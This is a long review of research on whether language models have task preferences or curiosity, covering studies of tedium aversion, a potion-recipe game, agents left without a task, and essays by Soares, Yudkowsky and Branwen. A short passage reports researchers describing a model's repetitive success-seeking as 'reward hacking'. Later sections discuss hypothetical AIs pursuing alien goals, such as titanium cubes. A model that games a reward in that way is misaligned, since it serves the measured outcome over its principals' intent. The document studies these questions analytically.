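The broadest study so far, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), tested 20 models from ten companies. The models had to begin each task they chose immediately, so their choices had consequences. In the first experiment, the models chose between two lists of the same kind of item, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of list involved tedious work (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three involved creative work (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).

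A model that simply wanted to write less would choose the shorter list equally often in both cases. Wang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve for each kind of task,

P(shorter) = σ(a + b log₂ T),

where T is the number of tokens that the shorter list required and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They averaged each curve over the model's usual range of lengths and subtracted the creative average from the tedious one. A model that chose the shorter list 80 percent of the time for tedious work and 50 percent of the time for creative work would have a gap of about 0.3.

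Most models avoided long lists of tedious work more than long lists of creative work, and this difference tended to be larger in models that scored higher on a general index of capability. The correlation between the difference and the capability score was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among nine that do not, which is not statistically significant with so few models. In both groups, more capable models were more likely to choose short tedious lists, and the more capable reasoning models were also more likely to choose longer creative ones.

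Models might avoid tedious tasks because of the risk of mistakes rather than boredom. Every item in a tedious task can be marked wrong, unlike a metaphor. A model that gets 1 percent of items wrong has a 45 percent chance of completing a list of 80 without a mistake, but only a 20 percent chance with a list of 160. If training rewarded only flawless answers, it would make sense for the model to choose the shorter list. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so if this explanation is right, their aversion should be weaker unless their training also punished mistakes more. A test could help separate the two explanations by adding long lists that are dull but impossible to get wrong, such as copying out one word hundreds of times.

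The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models prefer challenge. Inventing a joke acronym is creative, but it isn't clearly harder for a language model than sorting 160 words without showing any working. Both lists in a pair contained the same kind of item, so no model could choose harder work.

### Leisure or habit?

In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Wang and colleagues selected 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories such as troubleshooting and relationship advice, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let the models write on topics of their own choosing, then had a language model compose questions that could have prompted the resulting texts. For example, an essay on the hidden complexity of fungi became a casually worded question about what makes fungi so special.

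Nearly all the models liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept and to fix a problem. Product recommendations and ethical judgements came out badly with every model. The top and bottom categories were typically more than 600 Elo points apart. With a difference of d points, the chance that a model chooses the higher-rated question is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so 600 points corresponds to about 97 percent.

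This result is nearly circular because Wang and colleagues based the leisure questions on the models' free writing. That writing consists of what a model is most inclined to produce, and the questions invite more of it. Choosing them therefore shows a pull towards the familiar at least as much as a liking for reflection over work, even if, as Wang and colleagues argue, such preferences are the models' own. An agent seeking novelty should want to get away from its usual subjects.

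The leisure questions also differed from the others in that a machine wrote them. The models preferred well-written questions in general, so they may have favoured the leisure questions partly for their writing. Researchers could test this by composing questions in the same way from the models' answers to ordinary requests. They could also offer abstract questions on topics that the models rarely choose. If the models still favoured these, familiarity would be a less likely explanation.

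A further analysis covered 514 questions and 15 features. Questions gained 204 points if the model could be very helpful in answering them. They lost 310 points if the asker would not want to hear the honest answer, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 percent of the time. Open-ended questions about memory or fungi are unlikely to have unwelcome answers, so models may prefer them partly because they are safe.

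In the third experiment, the models chose between tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work from 44 occupations. They favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with one another less about these tasks than about the questions. The researchers corrected for some models' strong bias towards whichever option came first. The most extreme was Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1.

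### Free time

Wang and colleagues also asked the 20 models to write about anything they wanted, without giving them options to choose from. The models produced 400 pieces, and a language model labelled 336 of them "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common themes, and others included silence, stillness and imperfection. The models rarely wrote anything informative or instructive, although that is most of what users ask for.

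The models behaved less alike in a second setting, where they had "free time", a computer terminal and web access for up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro drew Mandelbrot sets and ran Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation in which patterns grow and die on a grid. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models tended to have trouble with the tools and stop early. More capable models used more turns, used the tools more and covered more topics per session.

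This activity looks more like curiosity than the essays do, particularly reading the news, from which the model could learn something new. It could not learn much from drawing a Mandelbrot set, since programmers have drawn them for decades and the training data must contain many examples. The larger number of topics may also just reflect longer sessions.

The models kept returning to the same subjects, but this is only weak evidence against a preference for novelty. Each session began without any memory of earlier ones, so nothing in a model's context showed that it had drawn the same set the day before. A better test would keep a record of previous sessions in the model's context and check whether it chose different subjects. Ten turns are too few to show this, so the experiments in which models choose their own goals over many turns are more informative.

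### Four possible sources

The simplest explanation for many of these preferences is that the models imitate human text. People complain about dull work, praise absorbing problems and write contemplative essays when they have no assignment. A network trained to predict their writing learns which choices different kinds of people would make. This could explain why the 20 models ranked the categories so similarly, with a median correlation of 0.79 between their rankings. The models may also have learned from one another, since developers train new models partly on text that older ones wrote.

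The second possibility is that developers trained the preference in, perhaps without naming it. Anthropic trains Claude to fit a constitution, a document describing the values and character the company wants the model to have. Eleos found that Mythos Preview's behaviour closely matched the part about Claude's nature, and the model named curiosity among its central values. If its training data portrayed Claude as curious, we would expect training to produce a preference for unusual problems, much as a novelty bonus would. But Anthropic also trains Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 to fit the same constitution, and these models have different favourite tasks, so character training can't be the whole explanation.

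Reinforcement learning on hard problems could also contribute. A problem produces no update when every attempt at it earns the same reward, so training mostly strengthens what a model does on problems that it sometimes solves. Claude models also prefer these problems, and their liking for coding tasks in GDPval fits this explanation too. However, the training normally assigns the problems, so it rewards a model for solving a hard problem but not for choosing it over an easy one. What the model learns from solving hard problems would have to generalize to choosing them.

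Finally, the preference could be a side effect of training for something else. If people rated long, rich answers more highly, a model might learn to favour tasks that allow them, just as the agents in simple games kept tendencies that had once coincided with reward. The difference in rank between technical work and real estate might have a similar origin, or it might come from an unmeasured feature of the tasks.

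Tedium aversion grows with capability, but this does not favour any one of these explanations, because more capable models imitate people more accurately and have generally also had more reinforcement learning. The trend is stronger among reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning may be responsible, but nine models per group are too few to establish a difference.

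### What "emergent" means here

Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. They argue that companies would lose money if their models avoided tedious work, that writing reflective essays has little to do with the rewards used after pretraining, and that nothing obvious in training would make a model dislike real estate.

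These points show that companies probably did not intend the preferences, but they are weaker evidence that training did not produce them. A company may reward a model thousands of times for converting temperatures correctly when asked, but this gives the model no reason to choose temperatures over metaphors. Training seldom offers such choices, so the objective leaves them largely open, and the model's choices will depend on whatever it learned for other reasons. A preference could also come directly from human text through pretraining, rather than from the rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, without base models (networks that have only been pretrained), they could not test which preferences come from that stage.

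Anthropic uses the word "emergent" more narrowly, for certain preferences Mythos Preview has about its own situation that the company did not directly train it to hold. Anthropic does not say this about the preference for difficult tasks, and its use of the word does not rule out indirect influence from the character data. Using influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to an output, the company found that the model's frequent expressions of doubt about its own experiences often traced back to character data on that subject. The same method might show which documents contributed to the model calling a problem "captivating", though it would be harder to apply to a choice between A and B.

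### Comparisons that would decide

Researchers could distinguish the four sources by measuring the difficulty slope in several versions of one model. Each source predicts a different result, if only one of them is at work:

| Source of the preference | Base model | Full training without character data | Full training without reinforcement on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Present | Present | Present |
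| Character training | Absent | Absent | Present |
| Reinforcement on hard tasks | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Side effect of other training | Absent | Present | Present |

Testing the base model takes the fewest resources of these comparisons, but it is awkward. A base model continues documents and has no settled character, so it may not follow an instruction to choose. When Anthropic interviewed the base version of Mythos 5, the answers were much less coherent than those of the trained versions and sometimes drifted into unrelated documents. Researchers could instead have the base model continue a story in which someone picks one of two tasks, and compare the probabilities it assigns to each. They would have to vary the person in the story, because a base model that can portray both a curious scholar and a bored clerk has both sets of preferences available. Character training might then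 select one set without creating it, in which case the preference would depend on two of the sources in the table.

Outsiders can already run this comparison on models whose base versions are public, such as Llama 3.1 8B. But the trained version of that model scored lowest for capability among the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested, and the less capable models had weaker preferences to explain. Anthropic has already put the same 35 questions about values and circumstances to the base version of Mythos 5 and three versions from later in training. Running the task families on those four versions would show at which stage the preference for difficulty appears. Leaving out the character data would require a second training run from the same base model, with everything else unchanged. Researchers could try that first on a small open model.

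## What do language models do when they set their own goals?

In the tests of task preference, researchers wrote the options and the model made each choice separately. A drive for novelty or challenge should be easier to see when a model sets its own goals repeatedly, with a record of what it has already done, because it then has to choose whether to move on from something it has mastered.

### The potion game

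*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier experiment. Players acted as apprentice alchemists who could brew six potions. Each potion had a fixed, secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a particular order. After each attempt, the flask either filled or stayed empty.

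The game began with 12 practice attempts, two at each potion. Players then chose which potion to try on each of 144 attempts. Finally, they took a surprise test on all six recipes. The people received no extra money or course credit for learning recipes.

Molinaro and colleagues turned the game into text and ran each model 50 times, giving it the full record of its earlier attempts at every step. One of the five, Centaur, is a model that its developers fine-tuned on psychology experiments so that it would imitate human choices. The averages were:

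| Player | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Chose the same potion as last time | Success while choosing freely | Success on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 63% | 35% | 26% | 17% |

People spread their attempts widely. The researchers measured this with entropy,

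H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of attempts that went to each potion. Choosing all six equally often gives the maximum of 1.79. People averaged 1.67, which is what a player would get from dividing attempts evenly among about 5.3 potions. GPT-5 averaged 0.12, equivalent to about 1.1 potions. Many people also went through the potions in repeated cycles, apparently to rehearse recipes they had worked out.

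In Molinaro and colleagues' sample game, four of the six potions are easy, needing only two ingredients, so random choice would pick an easy potion 67 percent of the time. People chose easy potions slightly less often than that, and GPT-5 chose them much more often. Claude chose easy potions 62 percent of the time on average, but that figure is misleading because the potion it chose most often was always the first on the list, whether it was easy or hard.

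GPT-5 scored low on the test because it typically learned one recipe and then brewed that potion again and again. Its median score was 17 percent, which is what a player scores by knowing one of the six recipes and getting the rest wrong. Its median success rate while choosing freely was 100 percent, so in a typical run it must have known a recipe almost from the start. It could have found one by luck during practice, since a player who never repeats a guess has about a 60 percent chance of finding at least one recipe in the 12 practice attempts.

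### The price of a second recipe

The potion game contains a version of the useless-information test. A player who knows one recipe can fill the flask on every remaining attempt, so learning other recipes is useless to someone who cares only about filling flasks. Trying to learn one also usually wastes an attempt, because a first guess at an unknown two-ingredient recipe succeeds only one time in 12.

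Learning all six recipes takes many failed attempts. A player who tries the possible orders one by one needs an average of 6.5 attempts for a two-ingredient recipe and 12.5 for a four-ingredient one. With four easy potions and two hard ones, that comes to 51 attempts, of which 45 fail. If the player then brews only known potions, the success rate over 144 attempts is 99/144, or 69 percent. Recipes found in practice, and hidden similarities between some recipes, would raise this rate a little. Gemini's rate was 70 percent, so it behaved much like a player who learns all six recipes this way. GPT-5 lost hardly any attempts to learning recipes.

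This is the best evidence so far of a language model giving something up for knowledge it had no stated use for. It doesn't show a drive for novelty, because a filled flask may be worth nothing to Gemini, so it may have given up nothing. Gemini may also have treated the six potions as a checklist. Adding new potions throughout the game would help test this, since a player seeking novelty would turn to the new potions before finishing the old ones, unlike a player completing a list.

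### Did the models take success as an instruction?

The prompt described a potion-making game and asked the model which potion it would like to create. It did not tell the model to succeed as often as possible or to learn the recipes. But developers train language models to complete tasks, and a model could easily take creating potions to be the task. In that case, repeating a known recipe is the best way to complete it. Molinaro and colleagues call this behaviour "reward hacking", which seems harsh if the model was doing what the prompt appeared to ask.

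Making the models reason did not bring GPT-5 closer to people. The researchers asked three models to think through each choice in up to 100 words:

| Model | Chose an easy potion | Repeated the last potion | Success on the surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% → 58% | 53% → 30% | 99% → 100% |
| GPT-5 | 93% → 88% | 93% → 98% | 22% → 32% |
| Qwen3 32B | 88% → 85% | 94% → 69% | 19% → 38% |

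GPT-5 repeated itself even more, as we would expect if it treated the game as a task of filling flasks. Telling models to act like a student taking part for course credit also made little difference for GPT-5 and Qwen3.

Claude's behaviour doesn't fit this explanation. It kept choosing the same potion although its median success rate was zero. An easy potion has only 12 possible recipes, so trying them in order would have solved it within 12 attempts. In a version of the game about acrobatic moves, Claude tested sequences more systematically and succeeded 45 percent of the time, but it still repeated its last choice on 96 percent of attempts.

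Another game suggests that some of the repetition is habit. Players filled fishing nets with one kind of seafood at a time, and switching to another kind meant losing the current catch. The prompt told the models to score as many points as possible, but repetition lowered their scores because switching was often the better choice. People stuck with their catch longer than they should have, and GPT-5 did so even longer, filling 36.7 nets on average compared with 38.6 for people. Claude switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

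Molinaro and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.4, play a reconstruction of the website that people had used. It chose easy potions 93 percent of the time, repeated its last choice 84 percent of the time and scored 18 percent on the test. So the text format was not the only reason that models differed from people. However, GPT-5.4 tended to repeat the same potion and ingredients whether or not they had worked, and it succeeded only 27 percent of the time while choosing freely. That looks more like Claude's problem than GPT-5's, and trouble reading the screen could have contributed.

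The researchers could test the implied instruction directly by telling the models to learn as many recipes as they can. If GPT-5 then learned all six, its original behaviour would mostly reflect how it had understood the task. The human result needs a similar check, because students in a psychology experiment may suspect that a test is coming.

### An agent told to explore

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models no task. He ran Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro three times each, for ten cycles per run. After each cycle, the program restarted the model with its full history and a note the model had written to itself. The model could store memories and message a human operator, who wrote only in reply.

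The 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Running experiments on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent started with ant colonies and came up with a "negative pheromone" that would steer a search algorithm away from bad routes. It worked out the mathematics for a small example and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run code, so it checked the program by reasoning through it and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and called the failed prediction a "fascinating result".

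These records look more like curiosity than anything in the potion game, but Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and instructed it to choose what to explore. An agent that explores after reading this is following instructions. The operator also encouraged exploration. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the system was there to observe what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it. The agent then defined curiosity as an inner drive to reduce uncertainty. The program also warned agents when their reflections became too similar between cycles, although this rarely happened in runs of ten cycles.

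Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and makes no claim that the agents are self-aware. He also stresses how consistent some models were across runs. That is less surprising than it seems, because he set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which leaves little room for variation. (Grok 4 still produced one run of each kind at a temperature of 0.)

The useless-information test can't be applied to these runs, because exploring carried no penalty and the agents had no other reward to give up. Even so, they varied widely in how much they used the operator, their only source of outside facts. On average, o3 sent 0.7 messages per run and Sonnet 4 sent 8.3. Most of what o3 produced must have come from knowledge it already had, though working out the consequences of a new idea is also a way of learning. A useful control would describe the agent as designed for a dull task, such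 as keeping records in order, and let it stop at any time.

### Reading the same files again

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, built four sets of files for agents to explore, modelled on public services such as a city's budget round and a hospital's ward planning. Each set contained problems that an attentive reader could find, including overdue reviews and gaps in the records. The files changed only when the agent changed them. Ten models worked under four prompts for up to 50 turns per run, for a total of 2,400 runs and 93,594 turns. Three of the prompts, such as "Do what you want," let the agent choose what to do. The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

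Kozachek and Srivastava classified 84.1 percent of all turns as exploration, but they counted any inspection of the files. Agents read a record for the first time in only 7.9 percent of turns and re-read files in 27.3 percent. In one run, Mistral Small repeated the same actions for all 50 turns and ended by re-reading the introductory file it had opened on the first turn.

Rereading is evidence against novelty seeking only if the agent still had unread files. Each set held nine to eleven files beyond the introductory ones, so an agent that read a new one each turn would soon have run out. But first-time reads total about 7,400, an average of at most about four per run with a free prompt, which suggests that many agents reread old files while others were still unopened. The turn labels may not match the file counts exactly. Counting the unopened files at each reread would show whether agents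 still had something new to read.

Under the free prompts, agents spent an average of 13.9 turns re-reading in an almost empty folder and 17.7 in the public-service files. This also suggests that agents did not prefer new material, because if they did, having more of it should have reduced re-reading.

Re-reading could also be a form of waiting. In 32.4 percent of runs with a free prompt, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no action for asking anyone. It had no indication that the files would never change, so it may have reread them to check for something new. Kozachek and Srivastava make no claims about intent or preference. Whether the agent said it needed instructions also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In one set of files, rephrasing the prompt moved the share of runs in which Qwen2.5 7B asked for instructions from 60 percent to either 0 or 100 percent.

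Only 18.7 percent of the runs with a free prompt produced a file or a self-chosen task, compared with 86.0 percent of runs with the summary task. Nine of the models mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 72 percent of their free runs, but worked on one in only 4.3 percent. Most of the agents showed no preference for unread files over ones they had already read, so reading a lot without acting on it is weak evidence that they valued information for its own sake.

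One run by Claude Sonnet 4 came closer to curiosity. It read each file once, wrote that its understanding was complete, and ended the session on turn nine. A curious reader would do the same, but so would an efficient assistant, since reading took no turns away from other work. A proper test would make the two compete, for instance by giving the agent a rewarded task, ten turns to do it in, and a folder of unfamiliar papers that it knows to be irrelevant. Many of the ten models are small and all are well behind the current leaders, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

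### Does a fixed network rule out curiosity?

Amayuelas and colleagues would not be surprised by these results. They argue that a language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so new observations change its input but not the function it computes. On their account, a curious agent needs four things:

1. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes.
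3. It chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects from them.
4. It keeps the improvement after the original observations have left its context.

An agent that is curious in an open-ended way must also decide for itself what to investigate.

Models with fixed weights still learn within their context, and Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions. But they argue that accumulating context does not make a model choose actions in order to learn, and that what the model learns disappears with the context.

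Their third condition matters most here, and fixed weights don't rule it out. The agent in the eleven-armed bandit had fixed weights when it gave up reward to pull the informative arm. Its exploration was learned, but the agent was certainly acting to learn. The fourth condition seems too strict, because a person with severe amnesia can still be curious about what is in a box.

Amayuelas and colleagues propose a behavioural test of the third condition for systems whose workings are hard to inspect. When actions have similar value for its task, the agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers remove the internal signal that rewards learning. Researchers can't remove the signal without knowing where it is, and they don't know this for a drive that training produced by accident. The first part of the test is easier to pass than the useless-information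 test, because an agent that expects to use the information later would also prefer the more informative action. Until someone tests such a system, Amayuelas and colleagues say, the right conclusion is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in it, not that it has none.

### Questions to users

Models can also seek information by asking the person they are talking to. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, classified questions from four public collections of conversations. They separated curiosity-oriented questions, which explore reasons, assumptions or alternatives, from those that clarify a request or keep the conversation going. Curiosity-oriented questions made up 17 to 28 percent of each collection's questions. In one collection, people wrote the assistant's replies, so its figure does not measure model behavior. The models in the other three are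 now old.

Borah and colleagues measure how a question functions in a conversation and make no claim about an inner state. Several of their categories have little to do with what the model might want to know. A tutor who already knows the answer can still usefully ask, "What assumptions are you making?" A clarifying question may be a more sincere request for information, but the model needs the reply to do its job. To pass the useless-information test, a model would have to ask about something that can't improve its answer, such as how the user first became interested in the subject, and give something up to ask.

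A model trained to please users may be penalized for asking questions. Borah and colleagues showed 50 people a total of 230 user messages, each with a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question as possible replies. The participants mostly preferred the direct answer, but they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking. Training on preferences like these would make a model ask fewer questions. A model that asks few questions may therefore have learned not to ask them, which would hide any interest it had in the answers.

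### What models say and what they do

Models often describe themselves as curious and say that they prefer creative work to repetitive work, but such a description would be of little help in predicting what GPT-5 does. In Szeider's experiment it designed and developed projects in all three runs, but in the potion game it mostly brewed one potion. Molinaro and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in their main experiment, which could explain part of the difference, but it repeated itself even more when they asked it to think step by step. The simpler explanation is that GPT-5 did what each prompt seemed to call for, which was exploring in Szeider's experiment and making potions in the game.

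In the potion task, GPT-5 chose one potion at a time, and each time the known recipe was the safest way to succeed. It never had to choose between a varied session and 144 copies of the same potion, so the result may be consistent with the aversion to tedious lists that models showed in pairwise choices, despite the apparent conflict. A dislike of monotony would have affected GPT-5's choices only if it considered the whole sequence, and the record of earlier attempts in its context was evidently not enough to make it do so.

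Gemini 2.5 Pro is the one model whose words and actions roughly agree. One of its agents defined curiosity as a drive to reduce uncertainty, and in the potion game it kept trying unsolved potions until it knew nearly every recipe. But the definition and the game came from separate experiments with different prompts. Researchers could test the match directly by asking a model, before the game starts, how it would like to divide its 144 attempts among the six potions, and then letting it play. They could repeat this with a small payment for every filled flask, to see whether the model still followed its plan when learning another recipe meant earning less.

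## Would a highly capable agent need curiosity, or keep it?

The agents and models described so far explored mainly when exploring raised their reward or when a prompt encouraged it. Some people expect more capable agents to be different. An agent has to know a great deal about the world to carry out long, difficult plans, so they argue that a sufficiently intelligent one would have to be curious. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, rejects this inference in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (Soares, 2023). *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* gives the argument at greater length in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Soares and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. A trait is convergent if agents with very different goals would all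 end up with it.

### Behaviour without the drive

Soares separates three senses of "curiosity". The word can mean behaviours that help an agent find out how the world works, a drive that evolution gave animals to produce those behaviours, or something that people value for its own sake. He accepts that a capable AI will need the behaviours but denies that it must therefore value curiosity for itself. Combined with the supplement, his argument runs as follows:

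1. An agent with difficult goals has to find things out. It must notice what surprises it and keep investigating until it has an explanation.
2. It can do this by estimating the value of information, without any liking for discovery.
3. An agent's need for the behaviour therefore doesn't show that it has the drive.
4. An agent that already makes these estimates would achieve less of what it wants if it gave itself the drive.
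5. So an agent that starts without the drive has no reason to add it.

Soares compares curiosity to survival. A robot fetching coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can work out that it won't be able to fetch the coffee if one hits it. In a later note, Soares relies on the same distinction to object that a paper confuses values with instrumental subgoals.

A natural objection is that curiosity often turns out to be useful in ways nobody could have calculated. For example, someone digs up an odd-looking patch of earth for no particular reason and finds treasure. According to the supplement, however, an agent can learn how often investigating odd things turns out to be worthwhile. Suppose that one odd patch in 500 hides something worth 1,000 minutes of work. Digging is then worth two minutes on average, so even without knowing what a particular patch hides, the agent should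 dig if digging takes one minute and walk on if the ground is frozen and digging would take five.

A highly capable agent that sought information without curiosity might choose what to investigate better than people do. Natural selection shaped human curiosity long before science existed, and students who enjoy the story of Thor throwing lightning bolts are often bored by the mathematics of real lightning, which is far more useful. People can also seek information without being curious about it, as when they read a dull manual because they want the result badly enough.

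A new agent must still get its estimates of the odds from training, from human writing or from its own mistakes, whereas animals inherit instincts about what is worth investigating. Exact calculation is also impossible in most real situations, since just 30 unknown yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a billion ways. A real agent would have to rely partly on rules of thumb, such as "look into whatever surprises you". Such a rule isn't a drive if the agent drops it whenever it can see that what it would learn is useless. But the more an agent depends on these rules, the harder it is for an observer to distinguish them from a drive.

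The supplement allows that some AIs may not calculate in this way. It says that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for random exploration might develop its own instincts about information, though it expects these to differ from human curiosity. If an agent kept following such instincts where they brought no reward, they would count as drives of its own. The argument that intelligence does not guarantee curiosity is therefore compatible with training sometimes producing such a drive by accident.

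### Why not add it anyway?

An intelligent agent wouldn't necessarily want curiosity just because it understood that curiosity is pleasant. The supplement illustrates this with an AI whose only goal is to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI considers redesigning itself to pursue happiness and correctly predicts that its future self would be glad of the change. It also predicts that its future self would use some resources on being happy and so make fewer cubes. It judges plans by the number of cubes, so it rejects this one. A person would likewise refuse a pill that created an obsession with titanium cubes, even knowing that anyone who took it would be grateful afterwards.

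An agent that already explores when it is useful would probably gain little from a pill that made it curious. Similarly, people open car doors to get into cars, and a drug that made them enjoy opening the doors wouldn't make them better at buying groceries. A chess player who loved pawns for their own sake would probably play worse than one who protected them only when it helped. AlphaZero is consistent with this, since it learned when to protect or give up its pieces without any reward for keeping them.

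The reasoning depends on the supplement's condition that the agent already accounts for information whose usefulness isn't obvious. Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agent did not account for such information, so it ate far more worms when it was also rewarded for novelty. If an agent like that could understand its own weakness, it would have a good reason to add a novelty reward, but only to get more worms, and it would do better with one it could switch off. An agent that knows its estimates are poor may therefore adopt a habit of exploring, but its poor estimates give it no reason to want novelty once the worms are gone.

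### Cheesecake and boredom

Yudkowsky had applied the same reasoning to boredom in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He ranks boredom among the three most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. People don't tire of breathing, which supports everything else they do, or of thinking, which is general enough to include endless variety. Between these extremes, they want a steady supply of activities that teach them something. He believes evolution gave humans this preference because it made them explore, but that they now value novelty for its own sake.

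An agent with no preference for novelty would explore on a different schedule from a curious one. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only paperclips. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather materials and make paperclips. As the improvements get smaller, it spends less time searching, and it ends up repeating the best method it knows.

The supplement retells this with cheesecake, because nobody can calculate the tastiest recipe in advance. An AI that controls a billion galaxies might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. When further tasting no longer promised a noticeable improvement, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind forever. It would understand that a human would find this unbearable, but would have no reason to mind.

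A small calculation shows why so little exploration is enough. Suppose the agent will eat n cheesecakes, and the quality of each new recipe is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It samples m recipes and then repeats the best. The best of m recipes has an average quality of m/(m + 1), so the expected total is

0.5m + (n − m) × m/(m + 1).

| Cheesecakes in total (n) | Best number to sample (m) | Share spent sampling | Average quality |
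|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 13% | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 140 | 1.4% | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,413 | 0.14% | 0.999 |

An agent with a longer future tries more recipes but spends a larger share of its life repeating itself. (If it could stop as soon as it found an excellent one, it would need fewer samples on average.)

Critics point out that in both examples the agent eventually runs out of things worth finding. An agent that wanted to prove new theorems, or that faced opponents who kept changing their strategies, might benefit from exploring for as long as it existed, and would then look permanently curious. Its exploration would still be learned or calculated, since it would stop if the theorems ran out, but an agent without a drive for novelty need not end up repeating itself.

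People may also want novelty less than Yudkowsky thinks. One commenter on his essay objects that many people are happy to keep winning the same way for years, and that they may want a new car mainly for status. Another contrasts people who can enjoy the same racing game thousands of times with those who need each new instalment of a long adventure series. Similarly, Ten and colleagues found that people differ widely in how much they seek learning progress.

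Yudkowsky also points out that a taste for novelty depends on what the agent counts as the same. A human gets bored replaying one level of a video game even if its colours change slightly each time. An alien that counted fewer things as the same might find each shade new and play that level forever. A network could acquire a drive for novelty that trivial changes would satisfy, just as television static triggered some of the curiosity rewards described earlier.

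### When curiosity pays

Gwern Branwen reaches a similar conclusion by considering training instead of planning. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, which he also posted as a reply to Soares, he argues that networks learn curiosity, like any other capability, only where it raises reward. He lists the conditions under which this happens:

- **The environment** must contain enough novelty that neither evolution nor a fixed strategy can deal with it in advance, but not so much that what the agent learns is useless.
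- **The agent** must be able to act on what it learns. Plants can't, and are never curious, while herbivores have less use for it than hunters.
- **Its lifetime** must be long enough to repay the cost of learning, which may be why the young are more curious than the old.
- **Its memory** must last until the knowledge becomes useful.

If any one of these is missing, he argues, curiosity stops being useful and does not emerge. The list overlaps with two of Rentschler and Roberts's conditions, recurring structure and memory.

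Branwen explains play in the same way. A kitten trips over its own paws while pouncing on imaginary prey, and an adult cat that hunted that badly would starve. The kitten has to practise because nobody can copy a trained adult brain into its skull and its genome is too small to encode the skill. The designers of a robot cat could copy a trained network into every new body. The network would only have to adjust to small differences between bodies, which networks trained in constantly varied simulations can do within seconds or minutes. If that failed, the robots could pool their raw experience, which animals can't do.

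Sharing experience might make curiosity unnecessary too. Human recordings and simulations could supply much of what a robot needs to know, including the results of foolish stunts people have already filmed. A large fleet of robots would also come across rare events without looking for them. Random actions work surprisingly well when an agent can make very many attempts.

If deliberate exploration were still necessary, Branwen thinks the best method for a fleet of robots might look like the opposite of curiosity. For example, 1,000 robots might face an unfamiliar kind of door. Their shared network gives a probability of 0.6 that the door opens with a push, 0.3 that it opens with a pull and 0.1 that it slides. The designers randomly assign each robot one hypothesis according to these probabilities, so about 600 robots push, 300 pull and 100 slide. Each robot acts as if its hypothesis were certain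 until it succeeds or breaks, and the shared network then learns from all of them. This is Thompson sampling spread across a population, and it lets the fleet explore efficiently without any robot being curious about how doors work.

Some of this reasoning applies more to robots than to very capable agents. A scientist's unsolved problem has no recorded solution to copy, and no simulator can supply facts that nobody knows. Copies of an agent that share experience each need to explore less, but someone or something still has to choose the experiments. Branwen's conditions for exploration to raise reward would often hold for an agent doing research over months. Such an agent would therefore be expected to learn to explore, but whether it would also develop a drive to explore remains open. Branwen expects an agent that explores optimally to place no value on information for its own sake, even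 if an observer would call it curious.

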